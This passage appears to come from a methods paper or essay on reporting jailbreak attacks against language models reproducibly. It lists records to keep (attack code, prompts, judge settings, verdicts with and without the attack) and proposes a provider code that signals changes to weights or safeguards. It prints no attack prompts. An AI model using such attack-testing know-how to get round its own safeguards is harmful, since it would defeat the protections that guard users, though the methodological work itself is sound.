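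- The target's exact model ID, the provider or host, and the dates of the first and last queries. For downloaded weights, the file hash, numerical precision and software version.
- The system message, chat template, temperature and maximum answer length.
- The attack's code and settings, any models that helped to write or select prompts, and the number of attempts per request.
- Every request, prompt and complete answer, including failures, empty replies and error messages.
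- The judge's version, instructions and cutoff, with human labels for about 100 answers.
- The verdict on every answer, both with the attack and without it.
- Results for one downloaded reference model, tested at the same time.

These practices add little work compared with running the experiment, since the harness already handles nearly all of it. The human labels take the most work, perhaps a day or two. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, the team can deposit them under controlled access and publish the hash and the verdicts.

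A team testing a closed model can't complete the record alone, because only the provider knows whether the weights behind a model ID stayed the same, which version of its safeguards was running, and whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. A provider might reasonably not want to reveal which filter blocked a request, since that would help attackers. But it could return an arbitrary code with each answer that changes whenever the weights, the safeguards or the hidden instructions change. Two teams could then tell whether they had tested the same service, while an attacker would learn little beyond the fact that something had changed.
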